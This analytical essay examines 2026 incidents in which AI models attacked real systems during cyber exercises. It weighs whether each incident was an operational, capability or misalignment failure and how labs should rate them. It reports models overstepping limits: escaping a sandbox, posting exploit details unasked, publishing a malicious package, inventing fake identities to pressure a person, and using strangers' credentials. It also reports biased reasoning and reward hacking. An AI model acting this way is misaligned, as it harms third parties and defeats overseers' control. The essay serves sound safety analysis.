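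The comparison makes this experiment valuable. The model misbehaved more than it had before the extra training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. In September, Anthropic reported results from a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, which used easy exploits to measure willingness rather than skill. A variant of Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack, which seems to be the same model, attacked in 38 per cent of runs. None of the eight production models did.

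The experiment shows that training on exploitable tasks can make a model willing to attack third parties. It can't show how much such training contributed to the real incidents, because all 80 of its environments were flawed, while flawed environments were a minority of Anthropic's normal mix. Mythos 5 also never carried out the simulated Hugging Face attack, despite its record elsewhere, so its problem may have a partly different cause.

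Anthropic looked for that origin and found no single cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2 to 3 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes and did not increase as training went on. The most common form was arguing that the tests wouldn't check something. In about 0.025 per cent of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the websites involved were mock-ups. This was true, but a model trained on mock-ups may learn to mistake real websites for them.

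Anthropic's decision to leave out some training environments may have mattered more. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without early forms of environments that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimate blocks its task. It left them out of the second version partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it even though its alignment scores were slightly worse. The company now calls leaving out these environments a mistake.

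A later comparison supports that view. Anthropic took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and continued training it on a broader set of alignment environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Both models came from the same checkpoint, so the difference is good evidence that training choices changed the inclination, though the test was again a simulation.

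### Could the set-up explain everything?

The strongest defence of the models is that their testers created the conditions for misconduct. The testers told the models to attack, removed the usual safeguards and set some unsolvable tasks. Anthropic stated in its prompts that there was no internet access, so a model that found a connection had reason to think it was part of the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit and couldn't. In an August statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI accepted that its own design choices and configurations had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

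Several experiments support the defence that the set-up is to blame, because the same model behaved better once its set-up improved. The research model gave up when it had an exit, and a note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7. OpenAI's product harness and prompt could cut out-of-scope attacks to under 1 per cent of their usual level. Thaman found that closing off obvious shortcuts reduced exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, with no significant loss of successful solutions.

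But the set-up can't explain why models behave so differently in the same test. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs and Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent, on the same kind of task with the scope stated. The models Thaman tested also differed widely on the standard tasks, which all had honest solutions. These gaps must come from something about the models, and Anthropic's experiments show that training can change it.

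The false statement about internet access doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. OpenAI's agents knew that they were out of scope, Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, and AISI had provided internet access openly. An instruction to hack doesn't seem to be necessary either, since Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59 per cent of runs in the sandbox simulation, which involved ordinary software work. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The sandbox results give some reason to doubt this, although those tasks couldn't be completed without crossing the boundary, and most ordinary work can be.

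OpenAI's result shows that a model can respect limits with the right prompt and harness (the software around it), but the same model attacked far more often without them. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so nobody can tell which one helped. Its report also calls the product ChatGPT in one passage and Codex, its coding tool, in another. The effect of a reminder faded within three turns for Mythos 5, so it might not last through a run of several days.

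The set-up explains most of the early Opus 4.6 incident, in which the model kept trying to stop. It also explains much of the Opus 4.7 incident, because a clear statement about permission changed the model's conduct. It is least convincing as an explanation for Mythos 5, which usually carried on despite better evidence and misbehaved in tests built by three different organisations. OpenAI's agents are an intermediate case, because impossible tasks led them to the message board, but most then joined an attack that at least some of them recognised as wrong.

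None of these experiments combined a solvable task, a clearly stated scope, a working exit and a run lasting days. Anthropic's simulations stated the scope but offered no honest solution. Thaman's tasks were solvable, but they were short and had no stated rules about shortcuts. If a model attacked outsiders even under all four conditions, its testers could no longer attribute the attack to the task.

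## Counting one event as evidence of both

A lab has to decide whether to treat a break-in as a security, capability or alignment problem. The choice affects who investigates it, where the public reads about it and what happens to the next model. Labs and outside experts classified the events of 2026 differently, and both OpenAI and Anthropic changed their classifications within weeks.

### Four positions

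In July, Anthropic considered its incidents mainly an operational failure. It had wrongly told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, so it thought it was arguably reasonable for them to take real systems for simulated ones. It also saw no sign that they pursued any goal except capturing the flag. The best argument for this position is that closing the internet connection would have prevented every incident, and Anthropic still believes that it would have.

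OpenAI first presented the Hugging Face breach mainly as a capability finding. On July 21, it wrote that the breach involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and implied that skills measured in tests also work in the real world. The models had found new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. One advantage of this position is that it doesn't depend on why the agents attacked.

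Wijk and colleagues call the breach a misalignment incident, mainly because agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined it anyway. Better containment would have stopped those agents without changing what they were willing to do.

By August 26, OpenAI had come to believe that several things went wrong at once. It named four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It also blamed missing safeguards and its own weak response to early warnings.

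These positions conflict less than they seem to. "Operational failure" explains how the harm came about, while "capability" and "misalignment" are claims about the model. An open connection can cause a break-in that also reveals a bad inclination in the model. OpenAI's later view is therefore the most accurate of the four, but listing contributing factors can be a way to avoid saying how much each one mattered. It is more useful to consider what each step of the event is evidence of.

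### Why Anthropic changed its assessment

Anthropic hedged its July classification from the start, writing that there was no perfectly sharp line between an operational failure and an alignment failure, and that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal whatever the model believed. But the classification relied heavily on the models' statements that they were in a simulation.

In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

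The evidence that changed Anthropic's view mostly concerns Mythos 5. In the replays, stronger signs of a real target barely changed what the model did. Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of answers shortly after it committed to publishing its malicious package, in about 15 per cent by action 250, and in almost none when it published the package around action 1,400.

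An honestly mistaken model should have become less sure that it was in a simulation as evidence against this accumulated. Part of the decline may have come from compacting the model's context (replacing it with a shorter version) at around action 870, when the answers changed abruptly. But most of the decline came before then.

One of Anthropic's reasons for optimism in July was that the newest of the three models had stopped attacking of its own accord, which fitted the idea that more advanced models behave better. After the replays, Anthropic says this may have been luck.

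The September ratings differ widely between models. Mythos 5 got the worst rating both for ignoring strong evidence that its environment was real and for disregarding whether that mattered. Opus 4.7 got only mild and middling ratings, although Anthropic had described its attack in July as the one with the most serious impact. The harm done is therefore a poor guide to how misaligned a model was, because it also depends on what the model happened to reach.

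Anthropic still says that the models never departed from their assigned exercises, and that their behaviour was a more severe form of what it had already seen, not a new kind of misalignment. The revision is well supported for Mythos 5 but less so for the early Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had assessed only preliminarily. Anthropic published its first classification a week after it began its search, too soon to have run any of these experiments. A lab publishing that quickly would do better to leave the question open.

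### OpenAI's lessons for security and for alignment

OpenAI's technical report covers the incident's lessons for security and for alignment in separate chapters. In the security chapter, OpenAI treats its agents as a preview of what criminals will soon use. It advises organisations to assume that such agents will find any misconfiguration, and to protect each system with several independent controls. This advice doesn't depend on why the agents attacked.

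The alignment chapter covers those reasons. OpenAI describes the behaviour as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The remedies are mostly changes to training. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and building environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

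OpenAI thus draws general conclusions from the incident about its models' skill, but far fewer about their inclinations. This is partly reasonable, because an attacker can deliberately recreate the conditions and a lab can remove them. But some of those conditions weren't rare at OpenAI. More than a fifth of the benchmark's tasks had never been solved, OpenAI values persistence in its models, and agents had already improvised ways to communicate during training. Calling the combination an outlier is reassuring only if OpenAI can prevent those conditions from occurring together in future.

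### The Mythos Preview escape

The clearest case for splitting an event comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7. A simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model escaped, developed a multi-step exploit to get onto the wider internet from a system that was supposed to reach only a few services, and sent the message. It then posted details of its exploit on several public but hard-to-find websites without being asked. According to Futurism, this was an earlier version of the model with weaker safeguards.

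The escape is good evidence of skill but almost no evidence of disposition, because the model was following an instruction. The posts are good evidence of disposition, because nobody had asked the model to publish a way around its own containment, and doing so could have helped others. Putting text on a website takes little skill. Anthropic interpreted the posts as an effort to demonstrate success.

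The internet exploit is harder to classify. Anthropic introduces it as one of the model's "more concerning actions", but the model had to get a message out somehow, so the instruction arguably covered the exploit. A clearer prompt would have specified which routes were allowed.

Outside observers have classified the episode differently. The AI Incident Database (2026) counts only the posts as an incident and explicitly excludes the escape and the requested email. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* includes the escape among examples of reckless, deceptive and unauthorised actions. The database's treatment is better because counting an instructed escape as disobedience would make a lab that tests its sandboxes thoroughly appear to have worse-behaved models than a lab that doesn't.

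### Difficulty against clarity of scope

The same approach works for the other public cases. The table sorts them by how hard the exploit was and how clearly the action was out of scope. Some events appear more than once because their steps belong in different places.

| | Basic weakness or ordinary access | Unknown vulnerability or multi-step exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Not clearly out of scope | o1-preview in 2024; early Opus 4.6; Opus 4.7; Anthropic's research model; Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview: instructed escape |
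| Clearly out of scope | Mythos Preview: unrequested posts; Mythos 5: package on PyPI; Mythos 5 at AISI: fake identities; OpenAI's agents: use of strangers' credentials | OpenAI's agents: takeover of the package repository and break-in at Hugging Face |

For the cases at the top left, the main remedy is a better test. The o1-preview model used an exposed interface to fix a broken target, Kimi K3 copied a public repository, and Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where the other three models could look. Opus 4.7 is close to the line because it knew its target was a real company but assumed it had authorisation.

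Mythos 5's package on PyPI belongs in the bottom row only because the model wrote early in the run that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay". No prompt had ruled this out, so the case would move up a row if the table counted only written rules. The AISI case belongs in the bottom row more clearly, because inventing people to pressure a volunteer is hard to mistake for part of an exercise, and the conduct also occurred in runs with complete instructions.

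OpenAI's case is the only one at the bottom right, where an event is strong evidence of both skill and inclination. The prompt is unpublished, but the agents' reasoning is enough to place the case there because some of them wrote that the attack was unauthorised. Meta's case can't be placed because too little is public about the vulnerability or the instructions.

### What the classification changes

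A system card usually reports capability and alignment in different chapters, so a single event can appear in only one of them. Anthropic described the whole Mythos Preview episode among its examples of reckless behaviour, where a reader who wanted to know how well the model could hack might not look. It would help to describe an event in full in one chapter and refer to it from the other, saying which steps count as evidence there.

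The summer's incidents led Anthropic to change one of its published risk levels. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. It reported the models' hacking skill separately. Anthropic seems right to have changed the misalignment risk level, since its models had mostly exploited basic weaknesses and the incidents revealed little new about their skill.

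OpenAI turned its incident into a simulated test that gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with surrounding infrastructure as bait. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, went after that infrastructure in 56 per cent of tests, and the newer Astra model never did. The result appears in the alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

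Capability thresholds work differently. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, a model rated High in a category needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model rated Critical needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown vulnerabilities of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
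- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Neither condition depends on a model's inclinations, so a model that attacks only when told to can still be Critical. Constant attempts to break out don't make a model Critical if it lacks the skill to succeed. Calling an event "misalignment" therefore doesn't trigger this threshold, although misalignment affects which safeguards a model needs once it has crossed a threshold.

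The boundary between the two can itself be disputed. In February, critics said OpenAI had failed to apply required misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, argued after the Hugging Face breach that this condition had now clearly been met, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*

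Either kind of evidence can delay a release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incident and early signs that Astra might be Critical as separate reasons for slowing down. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, held back its largest planned run until August 28, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Because OpenAI gave both reasons together, outsiders can't tell how much delay the incident alone would have caused. Monitoring is a more lasting burden, which OpenAI estimates takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

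### The review that OpenAI promised

On July 28, OpenAI said it would take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework once its investigation was complete. It does not appear to have published their conclusions.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical. On September 1 it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical. So OpenAI had not previously rated the research model behind most of the attack as Critical, but it hasn't explained why or said whether it rated that model at all.

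Several outside experts thought the incident met the definition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Nolan that the model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it didn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnson agreed that it did on a plain reading, but pointed out that "all severity levels" might require something more serious than the vulnerabilities used against Hugging Face. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

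The evidence for Astra suggests a demanding standard. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser onto the machine running it, and took full control of a hardened operating system by combining several vulnerabilities. A package repository and a dataset-processing service are less clearly hardened critical systems, and an excessive account permission helped the attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents also shared the work, while the definition refers to what "the model" can do.

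The second condition is harder for OpenAI to dismiss. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the incident had shown agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of its own threshold. If OpenAI thinks the target was hardened enough to justify a warning to the rest of the industry but not a Critical rating, it should explain why.

The answer would change little for the research model, because OpenAI has already shut it down, but it would matter for later models. Astra's rating came from planned evaluations, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether an unplanned incident can trigger the threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is rewriting the framework, so it could settle this question there.

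### Counting the same event twice

One break-in can be evidence of both a model's skill and its inclination, because those are different questions. Double counting becomes a problem when someone combines the answers into one estimate of risk.

Suppose a panel believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is both able and inclined to break into outsiders' systems. The odds are 1 to 9. An incident then occurs that is nine times as likely if the model is both as it is otherwise. The panel should multiply the odds by nine:

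1/9 × 9 = 1, or a probability of 50 per cent

That factor already covers skill and inclination, since a deliberate break-in needs both. But suppose the security team raises the panel's estimate because of the incident, and the alignment team then raises it again for the same reason:

1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, or a probability of 90 per cent

The numbers are invented, but the mistake is easy to make when two chapters of a system card describe the same event and a third gives the overall risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes relevant capabilities, such as keeping secrets, in the evidence for its alignment estimate, so adding a separate penalty for those capabilities would count them twice.

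Breaking the risk into stages makes this less likely:

risk of a successful attack = P(able) × P(attempts it, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it attempts it)

Each step of an event can then count as evidence for the term it bears on. For Mythos Preview, the instructed escape counts toward the first term and the unrequested posts toward the second. The second term has to be measured on attacks the model could carry out, or a lack of skill will look like restraint. Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack avoided this problem by making the exploits easy.

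Some traits affect both terms. Persistence helps a model finish long tasks, so it raises measured capability, but it also led OpenAI's agents to keep looking for workarounds when tasks were impossible. The second term is conditional on ability because, if the same training increases both skill and the willingness to cross limits, an average rate of misconduct taken from weaker models will be too low for stronger ones.

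Repeated evidence can also be mistaken for independent evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, which shows that the behaviour recurs in that set-up, but not that it would occur in others. OpenAI, Hugging Face and Wijk and colleagues all published accounts of the same breach, which should be counted as one event. A later test modelled on that breach provides new evidence about Astra, though a clean result is weaker evidence if OpenAI trained the model on similar situations.

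Labs can also make the opposite mistake and count an event as evidence of neither capability nor misalignment. The evaluators discard the score because the model cheated, and leave the incident out of the capability assessment. The alignment team attributes the behaviour to a broken test and treats it as an outlier. Each decision may be defensible, but together they leave the published ratings unchanged after a model has broken into another company. OpenAI's incident did lead to a training pause and new safeguards, but its effect on the capability rating of the model mainly responsible remains unknown.
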